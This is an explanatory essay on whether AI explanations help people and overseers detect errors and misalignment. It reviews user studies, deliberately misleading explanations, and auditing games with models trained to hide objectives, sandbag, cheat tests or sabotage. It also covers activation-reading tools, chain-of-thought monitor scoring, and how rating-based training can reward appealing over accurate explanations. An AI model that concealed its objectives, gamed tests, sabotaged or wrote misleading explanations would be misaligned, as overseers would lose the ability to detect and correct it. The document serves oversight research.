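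The researchers also tried giving people reasons for the two likeliest answers. If the AI called a review positive, for example, it highlighted the most negative passage as well as the most positive one. In a pilot study, people followed wrong advice less often, but they also lost some of the benefit of correct advice. Another version showed both sides only when the AI was unsure. People agreed with the AI less often in those cases, as the researchers had hoped, but did not make significantly better decisions overall. One difficulty may be that doubting an answer is easier than replacing it, since someone who rightly rejects the AI's answer to a multiple-choice question still has to find the correct one. *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) measures the two abilities separately, counting how often users judge an answer correctly and how often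 their feedback leads the model to fix a wrong one.

People do not always prefer the explanations that help them most. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020), participants judged from photographs of meals whether fat made up more than a certain share of the nutrients. A simulated AI gave them advice that was right three-quarters of the time. One type of explanation listed the main ingredients the AI had recognised. The other showed four photographs of meals that the AI classed as similar. In one case the AI mistook churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce, and anyone who compared the photographs could see the mistake.

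Participants recognised the AI's errors better when they saw photographs, but they preferred and trusted the lists. A separate group, asked to predict what the AI would decide, preferred and trusted the photographs. So a developer who asked people which explanations they liked could get opposite answers depending on the task, and in the realistic task, where people made their own decisions, would have chosen the less useful type. Buçinca and colleagues point out that predicting the AI's decision forces people to study its explanation, whereas people making their own decision can ignore it.

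Even experts' stated trust can be misleading. In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) built a model that advised on bail by classifying defendants as risky or not risky, partly based on their race and gender. The model was a set of readable rules, so they could show it directly to people who worked in law and criminal justice. They also produced an explanation that left out race and gender and included factors these experts expected to see, such as previous jail time and failures to appear in court. Experts who saw this explanation were 9.8 times more likely to trust the model than those who saw its actual rules.

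To produce the misleading explanation, Lakkaraju and Bastani adapted a method that searches for short if-then rules whose predictions match a model's as closely as possible. They barred race and gender from the rules and added a reward for each feature that users wanted to see. They also proved that an explanation can match every one of a model's predictions and still mislead people about whether to trust it, because other features can stand in for the forbidden ones. At the bank, if everyone in the penalised postcodes rented from a single landlord and nobody else did, a rule about the landlord would reproduce every score without mentioning postcodes.

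Lakkaraju and Bastani's approach resembles Herman's proposal to add the user's expectations to an explanation's error score, except that they set out to mislead. Their experiment shows that a developer could fool experts this way, but it doesn't measure how often ordinary explanations do so.

### Explanations written by language models

Language models can write a fluent argument for almost any answer, which might make the problem worse. Researchers tested this in 2026 with five groups of about 25 people and eight hard science problems from a benchmark based on India's engineering college entrance exam. A language model had answered four of the problems incorrectly. The participants were not experts and were not supposed to look anything up, so they had to judge each answer from what was on the screen.

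One group saw only the answer. A second also saw a post-hoc argument that the answer was right, and a third saw arguments both for and against it. The remaining groups saw either the model's reasoning trace (its chain of thought) or a summary of that trace. The last column of the table gives the share of accepted answers that were wrong, which the researchers called false trust:

| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Difference (points) | False trust |
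|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 | 47% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 | 44% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 | 42% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 | 44% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 | 41% |

(False trust here follows from the two acceptance rates. With equal numbers of right and wrong answers, the figure for the first group is 54.2 / (60.4 + 54.2), or 47%.)

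The researchers concluded that reasoning traces and one-sided arguments were persuasive but not informative, and that only arguments both for and against an answer helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. The table doesn't support this well. One-sided arguments raised acceptance of wrong answers by about 4 points, but of right answers by nearly 14. Reasoning traces did not change acceptance of wrong answers, and people who saw them could tell right from wrong just as well as people who saw both sides. False trust was highest in the group that saw no explanation.

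Arguments for and against still produced the lowest acceptance of wrong answers, 46.9% compared with 54.2% for the answer alone. This fits the pilot study by Bansal and colleagues and the hope behind debate, in which AI systems argue opposing sides before a judge. But each group made only about 100 judgements of wrong answers, so the difference amounts to roughly seven judgements. Chance alone could easily have produced it, since the standard error of the difference would be about 7 points even if the judgements were independent, and they were not, because each person judged four wrong answers. The same doubt applies to the differences in the fourth column.

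After each problem, participants said whether the explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. They said yes 83% of the time for one-sided arguments, 72% for arguments on both sides, 64% for summaries and 57% for reasoning traces. Yet the traces were the only texts the model had written while working on the problem. The researchers had generated the one-sided arguments separately, so these played no part in the model's reasoning, and the group that read them accepted the most wrong answers.

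The value of seeing both sides may also depend on what people already know. Participants who said they could not solve a problem judged 57% of answers correctly when they saw arguments for and against, compared with 47% when they saw the answer alone. Those who said they knew the answer immediately did worse with both sides, judging 62% correctly compared with 80% for the answer alone. These subgroups are even smaller, but a good argument against a correct answer could plausibly make someone who had it right doubt it.

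A larger experiment, reported in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026), found less benefit. Its 320 participants made 20 predictions each, either about whether a student would pass a class or about whether someone earned more than a certain income. Everyone saw a prediction from GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model. Three-quarters also saw an explanation, which the researchers had asked the model to write in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. The model was right roughly 70% of the time, and the researchers did not plant its errors.

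Explanations had no statistically significant effect on people's accuracy (p = 0.44). People followed the AI more often when they saw a neutral explanation than when they saw only its prediction. More persuasive wording did not increase this effect, and the effect was smaller with the most extreme version, perhaps because people found the exaggerated language unconvincing.

The model was right 70% of the time, so following it more often should have made people more accurate, as it did for the loan officer whose model was right 90% of the time. Accuracy didn't improve, apparently because many of the additional predictions people accepted were wrong. Without explanations, people followed the AI noticeably more when it was right than when it was wrong, and with explanations that difference shrank. Marusich and colleagues did not plan this analysis in advance and present it as exploratory. Still,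 the pattern is more worrying than the one in the science experiment because it suggests that explanations made people less able to tell good predictions from bad ones.

### When readers can check the answer

It may matter that nobody could have checked those explanations. Someone who reads that a student will probably pass because she studies several hours a week and wants to go to university can agree with all of it and still not know whether she passed. Readers can check other kinds of explanation. Most people could not say whether 8,633 is a prime number, but if they read that it is 89 × 97, they can multiply and be certain that it is not, whether or not the model actually found the answer that way.

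*Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026) cites Fok and Weld's argument that explanations help only when people can use them to verify the answer. It also cites work by Vasconcelos and others suggesting that people will do so only if it takes little enough effort. This would account for many of the disappointing results, including a meta-analysis, cited by Marusich and colleagues, in which explanations often failed to improve on predictions alone. It also suggests looking for explanations that make answers easier to verify.

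*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence of a benefit. It compared two kinds of task, in which students either completed abstract visual patterns or answered LSAT questions. The researchers fixed the AI's accuracy at 60% and put 20 students in each condition of these comparisons.

On the visual puzzles, written explanations from a language model did not improve accuracy any more than showing the AI's answer alone. Students who saw the explanations corrected the fewest AI mistakes of any group, although the differences between groups were not quite statistically significant (p = 0.055). In a related study that revealed the AI's answer and explanation in stages, explanations made people more confident without making them more accurate.

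On the LSAT questions, students who read the model's explanations were right 72.5% of the time, compared with 60% for the AI alone. No other group beat the AI, including those who saw expert-written explanations or the model's probabilities for each answer. The model's explanations, which helped students, also received the highest ratings for understanding and clarity.

The students still corrected only 47.5% of the AI's mistakes. Since 72.5% of all their answers were right, they must have answered about 89% of the questions correctly when the AI was right. The 47.5% figure calls for some caution, because Cohen and colleagues report the same test statistic for it as for overall accuracy, which is odd for two different measures.

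Cohen and colleagues think that the form of the explanation has to suit the task. To use a written explanation of a visual puzzle, people have to turn sentences back into shapes and positions and hold them in mind. An explanation of an LSAT question is in the same form as the question, so people can check each step of the argument instead of constructing it. In the abstract of the November 2026 version, Cohen and colleagues conclude that the best kind of support depends on the task. That fits the results better than the paper's closing section, where they still warn of a "Persuasion Paradox" and say little about the task on which explanations helped.

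It is less clear why Bansal and colleagues found no such benefit on LSAT questions. Their explanations were at most two sentences long. They condensed those for right answers from a preparation book, and one of the researchers wrote those for wrong answers in the same style. A short argument written to sound good may give readers little to check, while a longer one that sets out every step gives them more chances to find the faulty step. But the two experiments also differed in their participants, questions and AI, and any of these differences could be the reason.

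Readers can also check an explanation against other sources. Sun describes a fact-checking study in which people could easily open the documents that the AI's answer relied on. They were no more likely to accept wrong answers with explanations than without them, and they often commented that they had used the documents to spot persuasive but misleading explanations. People who reported relying more on the AI also used its explanations more, while those who relied on it less used the documents more. This association does not show that reading the documents made anyone more careful.

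How a model lays out its reasoning may affect how easily people can check it. Lim and colleagues had the language model GPT-5 solve the same problems in six formats, kept only the problems for which all six solutions reached the right answer, and planted a single error in some of the solutions. Fifty people then looked for the errors. When the reasoning was plain and step by step, they found the error 95.5% of the time and raised a false alarm on 7.7% of the correct solutions. With the most popular format, which stated a plan and then carried it out, they found the error 57.1% of the time and raised a false alarm on 19.2% of the correct solutions.

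Each person saw each format only once in this part of the study, so the false-alarm rates appear to come from two and five people out of 26, which is hardly a difference. The gap in finding errors, apparently 21 of 22 people against 12 of 21, is much harder to attribute to chance. Participants also read all six solutions to the same problem and could compare them, which an ordinary user could not do.

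Lim and colleagues emphasise that people's preferences did not match their performance. This is true of the plan format, but the mismatch is smaller than this suggests. Thirteen people preferred that format overall and eleven preferred plain reasoning, which also had the highest average ratings for ease of understanding and for how much people would rely on it. Another format, which breaks a problem into smaller ones, was the most popular choice for critical evaluation. That choice was mostly reasonable, because people found 90.5% of the format's planted errors, although it also had the most false alarms, at 20.8%.

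People may not need an explanation to know which answers to check. Cohen and colleagues calculated that, on the visual puzzles, letting the AI decide the cases where it gave its answer a high probability and letting people decide the rest would have been more accurate than any form of support they tried. They could not do the same for the LSAT questions, because the model usually gave its answer a high probability whether or not it was right.

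### How far the results apply outside the laboratory

Experimenters need plenty of mistakes to study, so they use AI systems that are wrong far more often than most people would tolerate. This can change which explanation looks best. In the science experiment, where half of the answers were wrong, people judged 60.4% of answers correctly both with reasoning traces and with arguments for and against. Suppose instead that only 20 answers in 1,000 were wrong, and that people accepted right and wrong answers at the same rates as before. With reasoning traces, they would accept 735 right answers and reject 9 wrong ones, judging about 74% correctly. With arguments for and against, they would accept 663 right answers and reject 11 wrong ones, judging about 67% correctly. The traces would therefore be the better choice for making users right as often as possible. Someone who cared mainly about catching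 mistakes would still choose the arguments, even though users would reject about 70 more right answers.

People would probably behave differently, though. If only one answer in 50 were wrong, they might stop reading explanations carefully, and then even a checkable explanation would help little. Lim and colleagues asked their participants to look for errors, and Marusich and colleagues told theirs after every decision whether it had been correct. Few users have either advantage. But many users know something about the subject, and they can search for information or ask the AI further questions, which most of these experiments did not allow. It is hard to say which of these differences matters more.

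Planted errors may be easier to notice than a model's own mistakes. A wrong number that a researcher inserts into a sound solution will often clash with the steps around it, but a model that goes wrong by itself may write a whole argument that fits its wrong answer, with no single step that looks out of place. The experiments with real mistakes are more informative about this, but those mistakes came from models such as GPT-4o, which are now well out of date. Newer models make fewer mistakes on tasks like these, and the remaining ones may be harder for people to notice.

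Almost all of these experiments counted people as successful if they made the right decision about an answer. A loan officer could decide every case correctly without discovering that the bank's model used postcodes, as long as the applicants it refused had debts that would have ruled them out anyway. The bail experiment is the exception, because the problem with its model was the reasons behind its answers. The experts who distrusted that model were mostly those who had seen the rules it actually used.

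## What an explanation must do to catch misalignment

The explanation shown to experts in the bail experiment mentioned neither race nor gender, so they trusted a model that used both. They could have seen the same explanation for a model that ignored both. An explanation is evidence of good behaviour only if it would probably have looked different had the system been misaligned.

### How much a reassuring account is worth

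Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, puts numbers on this condition. Suppose that 10% of systems of some type are misaligned, and that an overseer asks each system for an account of its behaviour. Of 1,000 systems, 900 are sound and 100 are misaligned. If 99% of the sound systems and 95% of the misaligned ones give a reassuring account, the overseer receives 891 + 95 = 986 reassuring accounts. The chance that any one of them comes from a misaligned system is

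(0.10 × 0.95) / (0.10 × 0.95 + 0.90 × 0.99) ≈ 9.6%

Reading the account lowers the estimated risk by less than half a percentage point. If only 40% of misaligned systems gave a reassuring account, the same calculation would give a risk of about 4.3%.

| | 95% of misaligned systems reassure | 40% of misaligned systems reassure |
|---|---|---|
| Reassuring accounts from sound systems | 891 of 900 | 891 of 900 |
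| Reassuring accounts from misaligned systems | 95 of 100 | 40 of 100 |
| Risk after a reassuring account | 9.6% | 4.3% |
| Risk after a worrying account | 36% | 87% |

The reassuring accounts in the two columns might be identical word for word. They differ in value only because misaligned systems produce one more often than the other, and a reader cannot learn this from the text.

The bank's letter is no evidence about whether the model used postcodes, because it would have read the same either way. The auditor's second run is very good evidence that the model did use them, because a model that ignored postcodes would have given 48 again.

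Collecting more accounts of the same kind helps less than it seems to, because a system that hides a fault once will probably hide it again. If ten reassuring accounts were independent, they would lower the risk to 6.9% even with the figures in the first column. Since they probably aren't, the tenth account may add almost nothing to the first.

### Planting a known flaw

Nobody has a large, labelled collection of naturally misaligned systems for measuring how often explanations reassure users about such systems, but researchers can make an artificial one. They plant a flaw in some systems and leave others alone, then check how often an explanation reveals the flaw where it exists and how often it suggests the flaw where it does not.

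In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, an early experiment, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested methods that draw heatmaps for image classifiers. They replaced a network's learned connection strengths with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, and redrew the heatmap after each step. This eventually destroyed everything the network had learned, so the heatmaps should have changed. Those from plain gradients and GradCAM did, but those from Guided Backprop and Guided GradCAM barely changed.

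In a second test, the researchers trained networks on images with shuffled labels, which the networks could only memorise. Guided Backprop still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, as if the network had learned to recognise it. Its heatmaps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines in an image without using a classifier. People may find such a heatmap convincing because it marks the object they would look at themselves.

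These results depend partly on the images. *Sanity Checks* used ordinary datasets, where there is often only one object to highlight. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images with several objects, only one of which determined the label, and both Guided Backprop and plain gradients passed. So the original failures do not prove that Guided Backprop always ignores the model. But a method that passes can still produce heatmaps that respond to the model and miss the fault that matters.

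In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) planted specific faults. In one case, they added a hospital's tag to the hand X-rays of children who had not reached puberty, then trained a model to estimate bone age. They counted a model as flawed if adding the tag to other X-rays switched its answer to "pre-puberty" more than 85% of the time, and as normal if no planted signal had such an effect more than 10% of the time.

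They then scored how closely each heatmap resembled an ideal one that highlighted only the tag, where 1 is a perfect match. Four methods scored between 0.65 and 0.81 with the flawed bone-age model, but they still scored between 0.46 and 0.61 with a normal model that ignored the tag. On a similar task with dog breeds, the plain gradient heatmap scored slightly higher when the model ignored the tag (0.76) than when the model relied on it (0.71). An overseer who saw the tag highlighted in that heatmap could not have told whether the model used it.

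The researchers also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, to rate whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Among those who did not know which misleading signals to look for, the median rating for flawed models was 4 without an explanation and 3 with any of the three types tested. The explanations may have raised some doubt, but 3 is only the middle of the scale, and one type also lowered the rating of normal models to 3. The only group that clearly rejected the flawed models, with a median of 2, knew about the signals and used a method that tests for concepts the user names in advance.

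That limitation is serious for oversight because the faults that most need finding are often ones nobody has thought of. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes how general the limitation is, arguing that some post-hoc explanations may detect misleading signals their users don't know about.

### Auditing games with language models

In 2025 Marks and colleagues applied the planted-flaw method to a language model that concealed its flaw. They ran an auditing game, in which one group gives a model a hidden objective and other teams try to discover it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes the model's training. The model first learned from documents about a fictitious Oxford study, which listed 52 biases supposedly shared by all reward models, the models that imitate human ratings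 in RLHF. The biases ranged from favoring chocolate in recipes to disfavoring advice to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of them and conceal that it was doing so.

The model's hidden objective was to do whatever it believed reward models would score highly. A team that noticed the model adding chocolate to an omelette recipe had found a symptom but still had to work out the cause. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams succeeded. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, earlier successes at this task relied crucially on access to the training data, which contained the documents about the biases. Outside auditors seldom have that access, and real misalignment may not come from such documents.

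Four teams are too few to show how reliable an audit is, and a team can't repeat the game once it knows the answer. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), which studied models that deliberately underperform, does not estimate detection rates because it had only one team of auditors, though it had ten models. It also warns that techniques that look promising once everyone knows which models are underperforming might not have worked in the blind game. This is much like the difference between participants who knew about the misleading signals and those who didn't.

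Automated auditors can repeat an auditing game many times. In 2025 Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reported that one such auditor uncovered seven of ten planted behaviours. *AuditBench* extends the approach to 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as secret loyalty to a country or flattering users. Sheshadri and colleagues used two methods to plant each behaviour and two methods to train the models not to confess. An auditor based on a small language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated every model 16 times with each set of tools.

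Using only ordinary conversation, the auditor identified 35.5% of the behaviours. The most successful tool raised this to 58.0%. With this tool, a helper model wrote many opening passages of plain text, and the audited model continued them outside the usual chat format, where it was more likely to reveal what it had learned. Tools that read or alter a model's internal activity helped less, and on models with the stronger training against confession they made the auditor slightly worse on average. Sometimes a tool's output contained a clue that the auditor did not use. For a model that cheated on programming tests, one tool showed internal features related to the format of competitive programming problems, but the auditor kept asking general questions about puzzles and code.

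Averaged over all tools, success ranged from 51.3% on the easiest group of models to 22.2% on the hardest. Nobody knows which group is more realistic. Suppose auditors gave a clean report to 99% of sound models and to every flawed model whose behaviour they failed to identify. A clean report would then lower a 10% prior risk to 5.2% if real misalignment resembled the easiest group, but only to 8.0% if it resembled the hardest.

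The figure of 99% is a guess, because all 56 models have a planted behaviour. The auditor also made ten predictions each time and succeeded if any one of them was right, with no penalty for wrong ones. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) did include sound models. A person working with an automated auditor identified all three models that the researchers had trained to sabotage Anthropic, and flagged neither of the two benign ones. This is encouraging, but five models are too few to estimate the rates of detection and false alarms well, and the saboteurs had not been trained in concealment.

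A successful audit is also hard to credit to a tool because, as *Pando* (2026) points out, auditors can sometimes get hidden information just by questioning the model. Its benchmark therefore uses models that follow a known decision tree, and controls how many questions the auditor may ask and whether the model explains itself.

### Translating internal activity into text

If a model's own account may be false, an overseer might prefer to read its activations, the lists of numbers that the network computes between reading a text and writing a reply. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained language models to answer questions about another model's activations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced the natural language autoencoder, which describes activations without being asked a question. One copy of the model describes an activation in words, and a second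 copy tries to reconstruct the activation from the description alone. Training rewards descriptions that allow a close reconstruction. The finished tools' reconstructions scored between 0.6 and 0.8, where 0 is no better than guessing the average activation and 1 is perfect.

A good reconstruction does not show that the description is true. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) explains that the reconstruction test checks whether a description contains enough information, but does not penalise false additions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found many such additions. For example, when a prompt asked for a rhyme about a carrot and a rabbit, their tool referred to a phrase about wearing a white jacket that was not in the prompt. Reconstruction improved during training, but the rate of false claims about the text stayed roughly the same.

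The researchers looked for ways to tell which claims to believe. Claims about the general theme of a text were more accurate than claims about details, and claims that recurred at neighbouring words were more often true. Deleting true claims harmed the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but not consistently enough to show whether a particular claim was true. The researchers also paraphrased descriptions and translated them into French to test whether the two copies were communicating through a private code in the wording. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, so such a code seems unlikely.

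Unlike the claims discussed so far, a description suggesting that a model suspects it is being tested can't be checked against the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore changed things that should affect the suspicion. When they rewrote test questions to look more like ordinary requests, signs of suspicion in the descriptions tended to fall. When they altered the activations to strengthen or weaken the suspicion, the signs rose or fell with it. This directly applies the condition from Bayes' rule, since the descriptions differed when the model's state should have. The descriptions still missed a good deal of suspicion. In one test, which gave the model a chance to blackmail an engineer, the tool found suspicion less often than the model openly expressed it, probably because the researchers sampled only 50 words or word fragments from each long response.

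A description may also draw on the describing tool's background knowledge rather than on the activations it is supposed to describe. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) found evidence that this may happen. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) notes the same problem for autoencoders, because the copy that writes the description starts with the same background knowledge as the model it describes. A guess based on that knowledge would read the same whatever the described model was computing, so it would be worthless as evidence.

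Later work tests these tools on the tasks that overseers need them for. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) measures how well descriptions support predictions when the original text is withheld, and separately checks the descriptions' claims against that text. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) tests whether descriptions reveal hidden knowledge, show that a hint misled the model, or show when the model silently makes something up. Scores on every test improved early in training, but further training could lower some of them. Activation oracles also give answers without any measure of confidence. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation* (Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp, 2026) compared five ways to estimate it. The best was to have the oracle score every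 possible answer, which again requires the auditor to know what to look for.

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that in the game with the fictitious Oxford study, auditors who hadn't seen the training data found the hidden motive 12% to 15% of the time when they used an autoencoder. Without one, they found it less than 3% of the time, even with other tools for reading the model's internal activity. If auditors using an autoencoder rarely report hidden motives in sound models, an overseer should take such a report seriously. But these auditors still missed the motive at least 85% of the time, so their failure to find one would be very weak evidence that a model had none.

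### Monitorability and how researchers score it

Audits usually examine a model before release, but overseers also need to notice misconduct while it happens. OpenAI defines monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict properties of interest about a system's behaviour, such as whether the system cheated on a task or relied on a hint. The monitor is usually another language model. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) presents 13 evaluations of three types. In some, researchers change the task, for example by adding a hint, and check whether the monitor can detect the change's effect on the answer. Others use problems with only a few possible solutions and check whether the monitor can identify the steps the model took. The rest check whether the monitor can predict a property that researchers can measure independently, such as whether a program cheated on its tests.

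The score combines two rates. Sensitivity is the share of cases with the property that the monitor flags, and specificity is the share of cases without it that the monitor correctly leaves alone. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) gives the formula as simply one multiplied by the other. (Its name, g-mean², refers to the square of the geometric mean of the two rates, which is the same thing.)

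Suppose that a model cheats on 50 of 1,000 tasks, and that a monitor has to identify them from the model's accounts of its work:

| What the monitor does | Cheating flagged | Honest work left alone | Accuracy | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts an account that always reassures | 0 of 50 | 950 of 950 | 95% | 0 × 1 = 0 |
| Raises the alarm every time | 50 of 50 | 0 of 950 | 5% | 1 × 0 = 0 |
| Flags half of all tasks at random | 25 of 50 | 475 of 950 | 50% | 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 |
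| Reads an informative account | 40 of 50 | 855 of 950 | 89.5% | 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 |

An account that always reassures gives the highest accuracy because cheating is rare, but it scores zero on this measure because nobody could use it to detect cheating. The two kinds of account in the Bayes example would score about 0.05 and 0.59, although 99% of sound systems reassure in both. Other measures do not guard against both constant reassurance and constant alarm. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) uses a score based only on how often monitors flag an influence that was present, so a monitor that flagged every case would get a perfect score.

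OpenAI found that in almost every setting, monitors that read a model's chain of thought did substantially better than monitors that saw only its actions and final outputs. Giving the monitor more time to reason also helped more when it could read the chain of thought. This may be because the same action can have an innocent cause or a bad one. For example, a correct answer looks the same whether the model worked it out or copied it from a hint, but the written reasoning may show which it did. However, monitors did very badly on a test of whether the model was trying to please the user. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and OpenAI warned that changes in training could make written reasoning less informative.

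A chain of thought can be incomplete and still be useful to a monitor. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang et al., 2026) gives the example of a model that does a long multiplication without writing down that 2 × 2 = 4. Its chain of thought is not fully faithful, but a monitor that knows the same fact can follow it. Faithfulness is also not enough if the chain of thought contains the relevant information in a form that the monitor cannot understand.

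The score can mislead when the property rarely occurs. In the tests with hints, researchers run the model on each problem 30 times with the hint and 30 times without, and keep the problems where the hint seems to have had an effect. Some of these effects are due to chance, so the monitor loses marks for missing an influence that did not exist. In one of OpenAI's training runs, the score for deliberate underperformance seemed to fall in the later stages. Guan and colleagues corrected this by using 60% of the repeated runs to choose the problems and the rest to calculate the score. This left too few problems for a reliable score in the later stages, because the model had largely stopped underperforming.

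OpenAI released much of its test suite in April 2026 so that others could report the same measure. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses it to compare a new model, Beam, with GLM-5.3-Flash, a model of similar size that shows its full chain of thought.

### Natural faults and false alarms

An explanation that reveals planted flaws might still miss ones that arise naturally. Training a model to have one narrow behaviour tends to leave obvious traces inside it, and Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that this may make their models easier to audit than models whose misalignment develops more diffusely.

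*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested three tools on faults that nobody had planted. The researchers collected strange responses from language models and edited the prompts to find the causes. One model, asked about a programming function whose inputs were named "max" and "min", misstated the range of the function's results in 26 of 30 attempts. When the researchers renamed the inputs "a" and "b", it made the mistake once in 30. An AI system then had to predict, from the original conversation, whether a given edit would change the behaviour. Activation oracles, an autoencoder and a third tool that reads activations did not improve the system's predictions, although all three had helped in auditing games.

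Karvonen and colleagues suggest that a planted behaviour shows up as something out of place, such as a secret word that appears nowhere in the conversation. The cause of a natural fault is often an ordinary part of the prompt. The tools usually described both the cause and the behaviour, but almost never the connection between them. The autoencoder's descriptions explicitly stated the causal link for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour.

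This is strong evidence against assuming that success on planted flaws will carry over. But the experiment could only use faults whose causes researchers can isolate by editing a prompt, and a capable reader can often guess those causes from the conversation alone. A concealed objective that came from training might be more like the planted flaws. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also report that their tool helped to explain a natural fault, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or other languages. The tool's descriptions suggested that the model had concluded, on weak evidence, that the user's first language was not English, which led the researchers to faulty training data. Karvonen and colleagues reply that a language model could have guessed the cause from a description of the behaviour. Still, a tool that points to the right guess early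 could save an overseer time.

Planted flaws are therefore better for rejecting explanations than for certifying them. They are probably easier to find than natural flaws, so overseers have good reason not to rely on an explanation that misses one. Revealing a planted flaw shows only that an explanation can catch flaws of that kind.

An auditor can find nearly every planted flaw and still raise many false alarms. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, trained eight models to predict how stroke patients would fare and planted one flaw in each of 24 copies. For example, some copies underestimated the risk for a group of patients, and others reversed the effect of a known risk factor. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI language model, audited all 32 models three times each by requesting predictions, much as the bank's auditor did. It found the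 planted flaw in 69 of its 72 audits of the flawed copies.

It also produced 1,089 other or overlapping reports of problems that a program could check against the models, and 60% failed the check. Most of these failures were real irregularities too small to count as problems under the researchers' rules, but 15% of all the checkable reports described something the program could not find in the model. The false alarms did little harm because the program could test each report automatically. They would do much more harm if a person had to investigate each one, or if every alarm stopped the system's work.

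When misconduct is rare, even a very specific monitor raises mostly false alarms. Suppose a system misbehaves in 10 of 10,000 tasks. A monitor with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity catches 9 of them and raises about 100 false alarms, so only one alarm in twelve is genuine. Its score is 0.89. Another monitor, with 70% sensitivity and 99.9% specificity, scores only 0.70 and catches 7 cases, but it raises only about 10 false alarms. To catch two more cases with the higher-scoring monitor, the overseer has to investigate about 92 more alarms. That could be worth it if the misconduct were sabotage, but probably not if it were a minor shortcut.

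## What happens when explanations are selected for approval

RLHF may already have selected a language model's explanations for approval before an auditor reads them. Herman feared the same kind of selection across a research field.

### The argument for worrying

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Raters see only part of what matters. They read the answer and the explanation, but they do not see what produced them and seldom have time to check every claim.
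2. Some of the features that raters like have little to do with accuracy.
3. Training gives a model's outputs more of whatever raises their ratings, whether or not anyone intended this.
4. Approval therefore rises faster than accuracy.

Suppose the bank trains a language model to write its refusal letters and pays people to rate them. The raters see each application and letter, but not how much the postcode affected the decision. They would probably prefer a letter about debts to one about the applicant's address, which would look like a mistake or an admission of wrongdoing. Letters that leave out the postcode therefore earn higher ratings, and the model learns to write them without anyone telling it to hide the postcode.

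The premises are plausible. In the 2026 experiment with science problems, for example, the explanations people most often found helpful had played no part in the AI's reasoning. But the conclusion is weaker than it may sound, because accuracy could also rise, though more slowly. A simple calculation shows when accuracy would rise.

### Choosing the best of 16

Suppose a model writes 16 explanations and a rater picks the one with the highest score, which is its accuracy plus its appeal. Appeal means everything else raters like, such as a confident tone. Accuracy and appeal vary independently, each following a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with a standard deviation of 1 unit.

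The standard deviation of the score is then √(1² + 1²) ≈ 1.41. On average, the highest of 16 draws from a normal distribution lies about 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner scores about 2.5 units more than a typical explanation. This gain is divided between accuracy and appeal in proportion to their variances, which are equal here, so the winner is about 1.25 units higher on each.

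If appeal varies three times as much as accuracy, the standard deviation of the score is √(1² + 3²) ≈ 3.16, and the winner scores about 5.6 units above average. But accuracy now accounts for only a tenth of the variance, so the winner is only about 0.56 units above average in accuracy and about 5.0 in appeal.

So accuracy still rises, even with raters who care far more about charm. For it to fall, accurate explanations have to be less appealing, as they might be if they mentioned the postcode. If accuracy and appeal have standard deviations a and b and a correlation of r, the gain in accuracy is

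1.77 × (a² + rab) / √(a² + b² + 2rab)

This is negative only when r is below −a/b, which is −1/3 when appeal varies three times as much as accuracy. A weaker trade-off slows the rise in accuracy without reversing it. If the model lacks the information it needs to give an accurate explanation, all 16 explanations may be equally inaccurate, and the rater can select only for appeal.

| | Gain in accuracy | Gain in appeal |
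|---|---|---|
| Equal spread, independent | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Appeal varies three times as much, independent | 0.56 | 5.0 |
| The same, with a correlation of −0.5 | −0.33 | 5.0 |
| Appeal has a spread of 3, accuracy does not vary | 0 | 5.3 |

In the second case, a developer who looked only at the scores would see an improvement of more than 5 units but could not tell that accuracy accounted for a tenth of it. The inaccurate explanations that are selected are also more appealing than inaccurate explanations were before selection. Users may still be better off, because the explanations they get are more accurate on the whole, but an overseer is worse off because the remaining faults are harder to notice.

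### Selection with a real reward model

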